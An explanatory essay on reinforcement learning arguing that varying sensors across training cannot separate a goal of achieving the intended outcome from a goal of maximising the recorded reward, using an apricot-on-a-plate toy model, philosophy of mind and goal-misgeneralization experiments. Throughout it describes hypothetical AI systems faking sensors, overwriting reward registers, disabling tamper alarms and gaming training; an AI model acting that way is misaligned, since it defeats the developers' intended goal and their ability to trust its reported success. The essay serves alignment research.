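# Why varying sensors cannot separate outcome-directed goals from goals over the reward signal itself

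## Outcomes, sensors and recorded reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, some process scores the result, and a training algorithm alters the system so that it does more of whatever scored well. In a simulated game, the program that runs the game also computes the score. For a task in the physical world, somebody has to watch the result, or install a sensor such as a camera or a set of scales, and turn the observations into a number. The training algorithm receives only this number, although the designers want a certain state of the world.

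A system trained like this may come to pursue the state of the world its designers want, the readings of the instruments, or the recorded reward itself, and these goals can look alike during training. Designers could vary the sensors from episode to episode, so that a system aiming at one particular camera scores badly whenever another instrument determines the reward. Within limits, this works against goals about particular sensors, but not against the goal of raising whatever value the training uses, because a system with that goal scores well however the designers arrange the training environments. This follows from how the training algorithm uses that value.

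### What the number does

A policy gives the probability of each action the system could take, for each thing the system might observe. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The recorded reward, R, is the number the training algorithm reads when it changes the parameters, and that change is called the update. For simplicity, this section treats R as one total per episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on the motives such training might produce, describes this as standard practice for language models.

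Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the aim of the procedure as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Where training covers many environments, the aim becomes an average over them:

J(π) = Σₑ p(e) · E[R | π, e]

Here π is the policy, p(e) is the share of episodes that take place in environment e, and E[R | π, e] is the recorded reward that π earns there on average. The algorithm cannot usually calculate J exactly, so it estimates which way to move. It runs the current policy for a batch of N episodes, makes a small change to the parameters, and starts again with fresh episodes. In the family of methods called policy gradients, the direction of the change is

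∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) · (Rᵢ − b)

The first factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action aᵢₜ more probable, where aᵢₜ is the action the system took in situation sᵢₜ at step t of episode i. The second factor is the episode's recorded reward minus a baseline b, such as the batch average. It determines how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less probable.

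The slides use the example of a robot that learns to fold a jacket, with a reward of 1 for a neat fold, 0.5 for a wrinkled one and 0 for none. Suppose one of four attempts gives a neat fold and the other three score 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives every action in the successful attempt a weight of +0.75 and every action in the others a weight of −0.25. The robot will tend to repeat what it did in the successful attempt, including any movements that contributed nothing to the fold.

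How well an episode went affects the update only through that weight. If a bad camera angle had led the scorer to give a crumpled heap a 1, the calculation would have been the same, and the robot would have become more likely to produce heaps. The same slides give an example with no faulty instrument. A simulated humanoid receives reward for forward velocity. In its early attempts it falls backwards, stands still, steps back, or falls on its face, and the update makes falling on its face more likely.

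OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a teaching text, includes a 128-line program that shows where the reward goes during training. The program picks each action from the observation alone. It stores rewards in a separate list and later uses them as weights for the update, so the policy never receives the reward as an input. A goal about recorded reward therefore need not be about anything the system perceives. It is about a value in the training machinery, which a capable system could know about in the same way it knows about other things it has never seen.

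The algorithm changes policies according to how well they do by J, but a policy that does well by J may not pursue J. Some theoretical work settles the question by definition. For example, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a reward signal. A trained network does not necessarily optimise one.

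### From the plate to the update

*Environmental goals*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a simple example. The designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and its reward is a button press from a human observer who sees an apricot on the plate. As long as the observer is right, learning to cause presses has the same result as learning to put an apricot on the plate.

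A chain of causes connects the fruit to the change in the agent. The outcome, a real apricot on the plate, affects the sensors. A sensor is any channel that carries information about the outcome, here the camera, a scale under the plate and the observer. Someone or something turns the readings into a judgement that the task is done. That judgement produces the recorded reward, which produces the update. Interference at any point along the chain changes everything after it but not what is on the plate.

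Arbital lists four ways in which a sufficiently capable agent could separate the button from the apricot:

- It could make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer.
- It could gain control of the physical button.
- It could change the relation between the button and the signal that reaches the agent.
- It could gain control of the reward channel itself.

The fake apricot breaks the chain at the start, between the plate and the observer's eyes. The other three methods leave the observer's eyesight and judgement intact and break the chain later. Arbital treats all four as one problem. The designers intended only one effective way to produce the reward signal, but an agent with more options has others.

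Everitt and colleagues describe a similar chain in which a program assigns the reward. The state of the world produces an observation, an implemented reward function turns the observation into a number, and the agent receives the number. Tampering here means raising the recorded reward by interfering with how it is measured, computed or stored, and they classify it by where it happens. In their example of tampering with the input, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. Their example of tampering with the function is a small grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, fix the rewards for a diamond and a rock, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. By their analysis, an agent that optimises its observed reward will set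 both to +1 and push in every diamond and rock it can find.

Standard formulations of reinforcement learning exclude all this by assuming that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption. Their simulator, also called REALab, drops the assumption by storing the reward in a register, which is a physical object in the simulated room. In the main version, the register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the reward. An agent that bumps the movable "offset" block corrupts the value until the next write. Bumping the "base" block corrupts later values too, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position but reads the value relative to its current position.

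More generally, a reward register is the place that stores or shows the number, such as two blocks, a memory address or a line in a log file. In REALab, a learning agent reads its reward from the register, so the number in the register is also the reward the agent receives. The two can differ in other systems, and this is the only difference between two of the goals below.

### Four goals, and what it takes to fit

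Saying that a system has a goal can imply more about its internal structure than is known. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among motives, says only that a motivation to seek X favours actions predicted to lead to X. This describes what the system does with its inputs, without claiming that a separate part of the network holds the goal. In this sense, four goals correspond to links of the chain.

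| Goal | What the system tries to bring about | In the apricot case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | The state of the world the designers want | A real apricot on the plate |
| Sensor goal | A certain reading from one or more sensors | The camera shows an apricot, or the observer reports one |
| Register goal | A high number in one particular place | The counter wired to the button reads high |
| Reward goal | A high value of whatever the update uses, wherever it is stored and however it is computed | The number that changes the agent is high, with or without a button |

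The first two rows differ in what the system aims at, and the training data may contain nothing that distinguishes them. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a teacher who shows a system a strawberry through a webcam. The teacher means the fruit that caused the image, but the system receives a pattern of pixels. If it learned that pattern as its goal, it might satisfy the goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

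The register goal and the reward goal are easier to confuse, because in ordinary training the number in the register and the number in the update are the same. *The behavioral selection model* separates them with a coding agent whose reward also appears in log files. If the agent edits the log and leaves the value used in training alone, the edit does nothing to reinforce the behaviour. If its best way to raise the logged number is to pass more test cases, it raises both, and the update favours it. So how well a register goal does in training depends on what the system is able to reach. For the reward goal, Redwood Research gives the opposite case: an agent that finds a bug through which it can overwrite the value used in training will take the opportunity, even if the tests fail and the logged reward is low. (The essay's own term "reward-seeker" is looser. It also covers a system that aims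 at something just before the reward in the chain, such as the score a reward model would assign.)

A goal fits training if, in every training environment, a capable system pursuing it scores at least as well as any other system with the same information and available actions. The score is the average recorded reward over the environment's randomness, so a system whose goal fits reaches the highest J available.

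The designers' own goal can easily fail to fit. In *The behavioral selection model*, the coding agent earns reward for every test it passes, including erroneous ones, so an agent that cares only about passing the correct tests misses some of the reward. The essay also finds several different kinds of motive that are "maximally fit": seeking reward, seeking some long-term end for which reward is a means, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn the maximum. Its measure differs slightly from the one here, since it counts a motive's influence on the deployed system, which is also affected by developers testing and discarding models. A goal can fit without being the one a system acquires, because which fitting goal training tends to produce, if any, depends on much besides the score.

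### Four sensors and a register

Invented numbers make it possible to calculate fit in a version of the apricot task. The plate now has four sensors. In each episode, a random draw with equal chances picks one sensor to decide the reward, and the system does not learn which. The reward is 10 if the chosen sensor reports an apricot and 0 otherwise. A real apricot makes all four sensors report one. A faked sensor reports an apricot whatever is on the plate, and faking one sensor does not affect the others.

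Each course of action also carries a penalty, which the training process subtracts:

| Action | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Supplying a real apricot | 3 |
| Faking a sensor | 1 for each sensor |
| Overwriting the register | 2 |

The penalties represent effort, such as time or energy. They are not punishments for cheating, and they apply whether or not anyone detects a fake. Overwriting the register secures the reward of 10 regardless of the sensors, but the system cannot reach the register at first.

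That last condition follows a toy problem in Arbital, which the entry describes as untested. In the first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range. Within that range, some features of the environment always stay at zero, and while they do, the reward equals 1 exactly when the apricot is there. In the second phase, the range widens and the agent can change those features. Some of their settings yield reward without an apricot and take less effort than producing one. The entry predicts that an agent trained with current methods would produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier route in the second.

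The first phase may contain no sign of the later switch. An agent with an outcome goal and an agent with a reward goal can both put apricots on the plate in every episode and earn the same recorded reward, so an update based on that reward cannot distinguish them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, makes the general point that very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Here the results diverge when the register comes within reach. The agent with the reward goal then has a new way to get reward. The agent with the outcome goal has no use for the register and uses any new options to put apricots on the plate more reliably, which meets Arbital's standard for a solution.

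## What varying the sensors can rule out

As long as the system can't reach the register, it can earn reward without an apricot only through the sensors. An obvious precaution is to avoid relying on any one sensor. In some episodes the designers remove the camera, and in others they unplug the scale, send the observer home, or tape a photograph of an apricot over the lens and let the scale decide the reward. A system that aims at the camera's reading then does badly in much of its training, while a real apricot still produces the right reading on every working sensor. If each sensor is sometimes absent, broken or fooled, the apricot seems to be the only thing that predicts reward throughout, so a system that scores well throughout must be aiming at the apricot.

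How far this common-cause argument holds depends on what a fake costs.

### The cost of faking every sensor

In the four-sensor task, a system whose only goal is for the camera to report an apricot will fake the camera's reading, since that has the smallest penalty, 1. The camera determines whether the system gets the reward of 10 in a quarter of the episodes, so the system averages 10/4 − 1 = 1.5. A real apricot has a penalty of 3 but satisfies all four sensors, so it earns 10 − 3 = 7.

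| Action | Average score if a fake costs 1 | Average score if a fake costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faking one sensor | 1.5 | 2 |
| Faking two | 3 | 4 |
| Faking three | 4.5 | 6 |
| Faking all four | 6 | 8 |
| Supplying a real apricot | 7 | 7 |

With either penalty for faking, pursuing the camera goal scores far below the best available action, so that goal does not fit. But when the penalty is 0.5 per fake, the best action is to fake everything, so training favours a system that never touches an apricot.

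To get the general condition, let n be the number of sensors, B the reward, f the cost of faking one sensor and c the cost of the real outcome. Faking k sensors earns k(B/n − f). Each extra fake changes the score by the same amount, so the best number to fake is either none or all n. Faking all of them earns B − nf, and the real outcome earns B − c. The real outcome therefore wins when

n × f > c

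provided that B exceeds c, since otherwise doing nothing is better still. The reward has dropped out of the comparison, so the designers cannot solve the problem by paying more for success. They can add sensors. With fakes at 0.5 each, six sensors only bring the two strategies level, and a seventh makes the apricot the better choice. Or they can keep four sensors and make each one cost more than 0.75 to fake.

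The factor n applies only if the system can't tell which sensor will decide the episode. If it can, it needs to fake only that one, which earns 10 − 1 = 9, more than the apricot's 7. The same is true if the designers vary the sensors openly, by leaving only one in the room. Removing the camera is the surest way to defeat a goal about the camera, because such a goal then gives the system no reason to do anything. But it also leaves fewer sensors, so faking all of them takes less effort.

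The formula also holds only if every sensor needs its own fake. A wax apricot of the right colour and weight would fool the camera, the scale and the observer together. If it cost 2, it would earn 8, and ten more cameras would make no difference. So c should be compared with the lowest cost of satisfying all the sensors at once, which is n × f only when the fakes are independent. Adding sensors that respond to different properties of the fruit, such as a chemical test alongside a camera, raises that cost more than adding duplicates does.

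### The combined goal

Even when the condition holds, it determines only which action is most advantageous, and more than one goal can lead to that action. For example, a system could have the goal of making every sensor that is present report an apricot. This goal doesn't depend on any particular sensor, so the system still pursues it when the camera is removed. If each fake takes 1 unit of effort, the easiest way to achieve the goal is to supply a real apricot, which takes 3 units instead of 4. A system with this combined goal will put apricots on the plate in every episode, just as a system with the outcome goal does.

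The combined goal leads the system to whichever method is cheaper, so the two scores are

combined goal: B − min(c, nf)

outcome goal: B − c

The combined goal does at least as well in training as the outcome goal for every choice of n, f and c, so training never favours the outcome goal. This still holds if the costs differ between environments, because the system can choose again in each one. Both goals fit when fakes are expensive, but only the combined goal fits when they are cheap. The two goals lead to different behaviour if fakes cost 1 throughout training and 0.5 afterwards, because the system with the combined goal then stops supplying apricots.

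Arbital proposes a small-scale demonstration that would have to overcome this problem. The algorithm should have a causal model of its surroundings and be able to learn a goal at any level of that model, including its own sense data. It should also be able to fool its own senses but should pursue the real object anyway.

Could the designers add an episode that separates the two? They would need one in which every sensor reports an apricot, there is no apricot, and the recorded reward is low. Something has to detect the missing fruit for the reward to be low. Suppose an inspector cuts the fruit open the next day and the designers hold back the reward until she reports. She is then one more sensor, and the combined goal takes in her report too. If she is very hard to fool, she may keep the cost of faking above c for years, which could be all the designers need in practice. The apricots would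 still depend on that cost. (The reward goal also survives every such addition, whatever the costs.)

### Dretske and the distality problem

Philosophers of mind have argued for forty years over a problem about perception that has the same structure, called the distality problem. When a worm crawls past a toad, the worm causes a pattern of light, the light causes an image on the toad's retina, and the image causes certain cells in the toad's midbrain to fire. The problem is to explain what makes the firing represent the worm, the distal (distant) cause, rather than the retinal image, a proximal (nearby) one.

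Teleosemantics, a family of theories, holds that a state represents whatever the mechanism behind it evolved to respond to. This alone does not determine whether the state represents an object or the sensory signal from it. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, the philosopher Karen Neander accepts that when a mechanism is selected for responding to worms by responding to patterns of light, it is selected for both. Training by reward is similar, since it reinforces putting apricots on plates by reinforcing whatever produces certain readings.

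In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Fred Dretske applies the common-cause argument to the question of what an internal state is about. As Garson reconstructs the argument in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Dretske concedes that for a bacterium with a single internal magnet, there is no principled way to choose between the distant cause and the nearby one. He then considers an animal that can detect a snake by sight or by sound, where either is enough to produce the same internal state. Because both produce the state equally well, it would be arbitrary to say that the state is about the visual impression or about the sound. The only choice that is not arbitrary is the snake, which causes both.

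Dretske recognized the objection that the state might represent "this visual impression or that sound", a disjunction of nearby stimuli that is present whenever the state occurs. Proposing a combined sensor goal applies the same objection to goals.

His reply relies on learning. Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. At any moment a finite list of stimuli would set off the rat's snake-detecting state. Because the list can grow, no fixed list gives a content that stays the same over the rat's life, but the snake does. Garson thinks this reply works and needs no principle beyond the observation that some animals learn in this way.

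The counterpart in training would be to keep introducing sensors that are new to the system. This rules out any goal defined by a fixed list of sensors, but not one defined as "whichever sensors decide the reward", because that description covers new sensors too. In Garson's similarly open-ended formulation, the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli its learning happens to recruit. That may be enough to show that the content is not a finite list, but it does not show that a trained system's goal concerns anything beyond its sensors if the system can understand what a sensor is.

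Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offers a different solution, which Garson and Balthazar both examine. It is based on perceptual constancy, the ability to register a stable property, such as an object's size, while the image on the retina changes. No single retinal pattern is present every time the toad's cells fire at a worm, so the worm is the only constant cause. To rule out that the cells represent the disjunction of all the patterns ("this pattern or that one, and so on"), Schulte adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural, meaning least disjunctive, of its normal causes. Garson calls this condition ad hoc.

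Balthazar's objection is more damaging because it does not need a disjunction. He imagines a visual system that treats the brightest region of a scene as white. It looks at a white surface and a grey one that reflects half as much light. If the lighting on both changes together, the amount of light from each changes, but the white surface always sends twice as much as the grey. The system gets the colours right every time by responding to a property of the incoming light, "being the brightest region", which was present whenever whiteness was. The system errs only under uneven light. With illumination of 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, it receives 3 from the white and 4.5 from the grey, and sees the grey surface as white. So the raw stimuli can vary while a more abstract property of them, such as "the deciding sensor reports an apricot", stays constant.

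He also notes that the ability to cope with variation supports Schulte's argument only if the variation occurred in the history that selected the mechanism. Similarly, spare sensors that the designers never used in training would have ruled out nothing.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd tried to avoid Dretske's appeal to learning. In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) describes Lloyd's imaginary creature Squint, which moves forward when two light detectors with overlapping fields of view fire together. One light in the overlap will set off both detectors, but so will two lights, one in each of the outer areas. Lloyd excludes the pair partly by stipulating that a state can represent only a single natural event, and partly because one light is a likelier cause than two at once. The appeal to likelihood is reasonable for a creature that only watches. But a system that acts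 can arrange both lights on purpose, and then the effort this takes matters more than how often it would happen by chance.

No solution is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the problem in a form close to the combined goal, asking why a state means "dog" rather than some complex function of everything between the dog and the state. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer information-based theories also place content at the wrong distance along the causal chain.

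Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, ask what would count as evidence that a state means one thing rather than another, and set aside the question of what gives it that meaning. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical score that penalizes a model for each adjustable parameter, because simpler models that allow for some error often predict better than complex ones that allow for none. That could favour "apricot" over a long list of readings. Whether a training process similarly favours simple goals, and whether "apricot" would be simpler for a neural network than "what the sensors report", are empirical questions.

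### Invariant prediction

Statisticians have turned the intuition behind the common-cause argument into a method, with stated conditions under which it works. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published it in 2016. A researcher wants to know which of several measured variables directly cause a quantity Y, and has data from several environments in which something has disturbed those variables. If a set S contains all the direct causes of Y, and none of its effects, then Y should depend on S in the same way everywhere:

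P(Y | S, e) = P(Y | S) for every environment e

A variable that merely correlates with Y will usually fail this test once some environment disturbs it. The method tries every set of variables and keeps only those that appear in every set that passes. With high probability, every variable it keeps is a direct cause of Y.

The method may miss some direct causes of Y because it keeps only the variables shared by every set that passes. If the environments are nearly alike, many different sets pass, and they may have no variables in common. To find all the direct causes, the environments must disturb enough of the variables other than Y. In simple linear models, a separate intervention on each of those variables is enough. The environments may affect Y only through its causes. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2019 with invariant risk minimization, which looks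 for features of the data for which the same final predictor is the best available in every training environment.

To apply this to the apricot, we have to choose Y. The designers would like Y to be the presence of an apricot, but they need sensors because they cannot record that directly. Training records the reward instead. The direct cause of the reward is the reading of the sensor that decides the episode, and the apricot is a cause further back in the chain.

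If the deciding sensor is always right, the apricot and the deciding reading predict reward equally well in every environment, and variation cannot separate them. Now suppose that in a few episodes the deciding camera registers a wax apricot as a real one. The reward is 10 in those episodes although there is no apricot, so the relation between apricot and reward changes from one environment to another, while the relation between the deciding reading and reward stays the same. The invariance test would therefore keep the reading and reject the apricot.

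So, contrary to the common-cause argument, fooled sensors do not always help. A fooled sensor is evidence against a goal about that sensor if a different sensor decides the reward, but it is evidence against a goal about the apricot if the fooled sensor decides the reward.

Varying the sensors is more likely to separate the two kinds of goal in a system that has no concept of its sensors. If the system cannot represent the reading that determines reward, the apricot may be the nearest cause of reward that it can represent. This advantage shrinks as systems come to understand the instruments around them.

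### Moving the coin

The best-known experiments on varying the environment used small neural networks in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) modified CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put it at a random accessible place. The trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

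"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the tall wall" had all earned the same reward in every training level, so the team needed further experiments to establish that the agent was heading right and not towards the wall.

They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. At 2%, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the tests. With that share, a policy that ignored the coin would have lost at most 0.2 points per episode on average (2% of 10), and this was enough to change what the agents learned. Larger shares made the agents more reliable still.

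An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often a policy would touch an invisible coin, and found that even agents trained without any variation missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate implies. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. Its margin over a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random was only 3.63%, and avoiding monsters and lava could account for that margin.

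The variation need not cover every case the agent will meet. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. Limited variation worked less well in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that was initially always in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably marked the cheese's position. A goal can therefore keep influencing behaviour for some time after it stops fitting the reward perfectly.

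*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later paper, also varies the share of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour, and compares training methods on maze tasks. In nearly every configuration, the agents did well on levels where both goals lead to the same behaviour. Where they did badly on the other levels, they were still capable of pursuing the proxy, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the game.

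These results support using sensor variation to rule out goals like "go right". They are less relevant to the combined goal, because CoinRun has no fallible sensor. Nothing the agent does can make the game register a coin it has not touched, so CoinRun is like a version of the apricot task in which faking is impossible. "Go right" failed when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because the reward moved with it. Designers who depend on instruments have no comparable way to make the reward follow the apricot when all the instruments are wrong.

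### Means and ends

Keys and Chests, another of their games, separates a goal from a means to it. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and every chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were useless.

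*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, proves several theorems about confusing terminal goals (ends in themselves) with instrumental ones (means), but none of them concerns varied environments. The paper studies the case in which the reward function itself contains the confusion and the agent optimises it perfectly. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong thing from it.

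Their main example has three states. A common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental state −1, and a terminal state a large reward M. The agent must pass through the instrumental state to reach the terminal one, and after each success it spends a long time back in the common state. Suppose the designers' reward function mistakenly gives M/20 for the instrumental state. Under that function, a full round earns about M/100 per step if it takes 100 steps, while staying in the instrumental state earns M/20 per step. The agent therefore stays there for ever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. The first theorem generalises this result to any fixed degree of confusion in this environment, however slight, provided M is large enough and successes are rare enough.

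The other two theorems explain where such a reward function might come from. People comparing two courses of action tend to consider what each will lead to later, but a common method of learning rewards from their choices assumes that they judge only what has happened so far. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited data on single-step choices, this method recovers the long-run value of each state rather than its reward. In the three-state example, the agent again ends up in the instrumental state.

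Varying the environment might help here, because the value of a key depends on how many chests there are, while the value of an open chest does not. Showing this would take a separate proof, which would concern what the people making the comparisons want. It would not distinguish a system that aims at open chests from one that aims at the sensors that report them.

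## Why a goal about recorded reward fits every training environment

Varying the sensors defeats a goal about the camera, but a system that aims at the recorded reward can adapt, because every training episode has a recorded reward and the update always uses it. The argument has four steps, followed by a separate claim that they do not establish:

1. The update favours behaviour that raises recorded reward.
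2. A capable system with the reward goal therefore scores at least as well as any other system in every training environment.
3. Varying the sensors changes what determines the reward, but the update still reads the reward.
4. So no choice of training environments gives the training process evidence against the reward goal.
5. A goal that fits every training environment may be the goal the system learns.

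Premise 1 restates the policy gradient formula, in which an action becomes more probable when its episode earned more than the baseline. Designers could weaken this link by changing what the update credits an action with. Premise 3 holds because the formula contains R but nothing about cameras or scales. If the camera decides one episode and the scale the next, the number enters the calculation at the same point. (Designers could also vary where the number comes from and how it reaches the update, which goes further than varying the sensors.)

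In premise 4, "evidence" against a goal means only that systems with that goal score worse than others, because the training process responds only to recorded reward. People watching the system, however, have some reason to doubt that it has the reward goal if it could easily raise its reward by tampering and doesn't. *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, an alignment researcher's running thread of brief posts, suggests using this to set a trap in which developers make the reward signal easy to tamper with and commit to leaving the high reward in place for a good while afterwards.

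Redwood Research describes a similar experiment, the honest test, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. A system that cares only about its current reward should in theory set that reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards. But it may not believe the offer, and developers who train against the results may just teach it to believe such offers less. Developers can learn things from these tests that they can't learn from the score, so premise 4 doesn't apply to them.

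Premise 5 needs its own defence, because several goals can fit the same training. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, for instance, argues that a system trained by reward will not necessarily value reward for its own sake.

### The proof

Take all the policies that a system with certain information and certain available actions could follow. For each environment e, let m(e) be the highest average recorded reward that any of these policies earns there:

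m(e) = max over π of E[R | π, e]

A capable system with the reward goal chooses whatever actions have the highest expected recorded reward. Call its policy π*. It earns m(e) in each environment, and no other policy earns more than that. Multiplying by the share of episodes in each environment and adding up gives

J(π) = Σₑ p(e) · E[R | π, e] ≤ Σₑ p(e) · m(e) = J(π*)

The proof works for any list of environments and any shares p(e). If the designers add a fifth sensor, m(e) may change, but the system with the reward goal will still earn the new maximum. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking emerges in training, likewise describes reward-seeking as always fit under reinforcement learning.

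This is close to a tautology, since it says that a system that is good at getting reward gets a lot of it. The conditions are more substantive, and one of them concerns what counts as an environment. In the apricot task, a hidden draw picks the sensor that decides the reward. If each result of the draw were a separate environment, always faking the camera would get 9 where the camera decides. That is more than the 7 from a real apricot, so the reward goal would not fit. But the same policy gets −1 in the other three cases, and the system cannot know which case it is in. Situations that the system can't tell apart therefore have to count as one environment, with the draw as part of its randomness.

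### Overwriting the register

When a system can't reach the register, it earns the most reward, 7, by putting a real apricot on the plate. A system with the reward goal and a system with the outcome goal therefore both do this.

Once the register is within reach, overwriting it earns 10 − 2 = 8.

| Goal | Register out of reach | Register within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | Real apricot, 7 | Real apricot, 7 |
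| Combined sensor goal | Real apricot, 7 | Real apricot, 7 |
| Reward goal | Real apricot, 7 | Overwriting, 8 |

The combined goal of making every sensor present report an apricot fit every variation of the sensors. It doesn't fit here, because overwriting the register doesn't change the sensors' readings. A system with that goal keeps supplying apricots and gives up 1 point per episode, just as a system with the outcome goal does.

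If the designers keep the register out of reach throughout training, the outcome goal and the reward goal earn the same reward. If the register is within reach in a tenth of the training episodes, the outcome goal earns 0.1 less on average. The outcome goal can never earn more, because the reward goal already earns m(e), the maximum reward in environment e. The outcome goal can earn as much only if it leads to one of the highest-scoring actions in every training environment.

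Even accurate sensors and a secure register don't guarantee that an outcome goal will score as well as a goal about recorded reward. Suppose the apricot rolls off the plate in one episode out of a hundred unless the system stands guard, and standing guard adds a penalty of 0.5. The average score is 9.9 − 3 = 6.9 without a guard and 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 with one. A system whose overriding goal is an apricot on the plate will stand guard and score 0.4 less on average. The outcome goal matches the goal about recorded reward only if it weighs the outcome against effort in the same proportion as the reward does.

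The designers could punish tampering with an alarm that cancels the reward whenever anything alters the register. Overwriting the register then earns −2, so a system with the reward goal goes back to apricots and scores 7. This restores the tie but gives the outcome goal no advantage. The alarm also works only while disabling it lowers the score by more than 1, since below that the system does better by disabling the alarm and then overwriting the register.

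Arbital considers a training scheme that repeatedly widens the agent's options. Each time, the agent gets an easier way to obtain reward without an apricot, and a signal like this marks that way as fake. Later the designers change the algorithm, switch off the signal and widen the options further, hoping that the agent has learned not to interfere in general. Arbital also requires that the agent be able to interfere with the signal itself at some point, because otherwise the experiment would leave out the problem it is supposed to represent. As long as the signal affects the reward, an agent with the reward goal takes the signal into account, and the goal still fits.

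### What the system has to know

The proof assumes that the system knows what earns reward or can work it out. If a system with the reward goal wrongly believes that the camera determines the reward in every episode, it fakes the camera and averages 1.5. A system with the outcome goal earns 7 without knowing how the reward works. An outcome goal can therefore earn more reward than a reward goal when the system understands apricots but doesn't understand its own training.

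The system does not need complete knowledge, because a wrong belief loses it points only when that belief changes what it does. If it has no idea which of the four sensors matters, its best strategy is to satisfy them all, and the easiest way to do that is with a real apricot.

Optimisation also has to be good enough to find the behaviour that scores best, because the update can only reinforce what the system tries. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of overwriting the register in any episode, there is about a 90% chance that it will never do so in 100,000 episodes, in which case the extra point will have no effect on it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that the training would have favoured, because they never tried them.

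The remaining condition is that no other term decides the result. Many training methods include a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that they maximise

J(π) − β · D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the original model's policy, D measures how far the new policy differs from it (usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the register is within reach, and the original model overwrites it in one episode out of 10,000 and supplies an apricot in the rest. Overwriting earns 1 point more than the apricot, and under the best policy the odds of overwriting are

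original odds × e^(1/β) = (1/9,999) × e^(1/β)

The best policy overwrites the register in only about 1.5% of episodes when β is 0.2, but in almost every episode when β is 0.05. A strong enough penalty can therefore preserve a habit of supplying apricots that recorded reward alone would have removed. Some implementations subtract the penalty from the recorded reward itself, and then a goal about recorded reward includes the penalty and fits the training environment again.

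### Which reward, and in which episodes

The goal has to match whatever the update uses, and this isn't always the total reward for the episode. When reward arrives at several points, basic policy gradient methods reinforce an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the system can take 10 points now or 12 points twenty steps later. The later reward contributes 0.99²⁰ × 12 ≈ 9.8 to the return, so the update favours taking the 10. A system that aims at the highest undiscounted total waits for the 12 and gets a lower return.

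Redwood Research calls a system that aims at Gₜ a "return-on-the-action seeker". If there is one reward at the end of the episode and no discounting, it behaves exactly like a system that aims at the episode's total reward. Otherwise the two may behave differently, and the goal about Gₜ is the one that fits. The reward goal covers both cases because it concerns whatever value the update uses. For the same reason, a system needs quite specific knowledge of the training algorithm to fit perfectly.

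J also counts only the episodes that training uses. Ngo imagines developers credibly telling an agent that they will train on an episode only if the agent misbehaves badly in it. He thinks an agent that wants reward in training episodes would misbehave just enough to get the episode included. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies in the same thread that the misbehaviour would receive low reward in those episodes, so the update would make it less likely. On this account, training favours getting high reward in an episode if it is used for training, but does not favour sacrificing reward to get the episode used.

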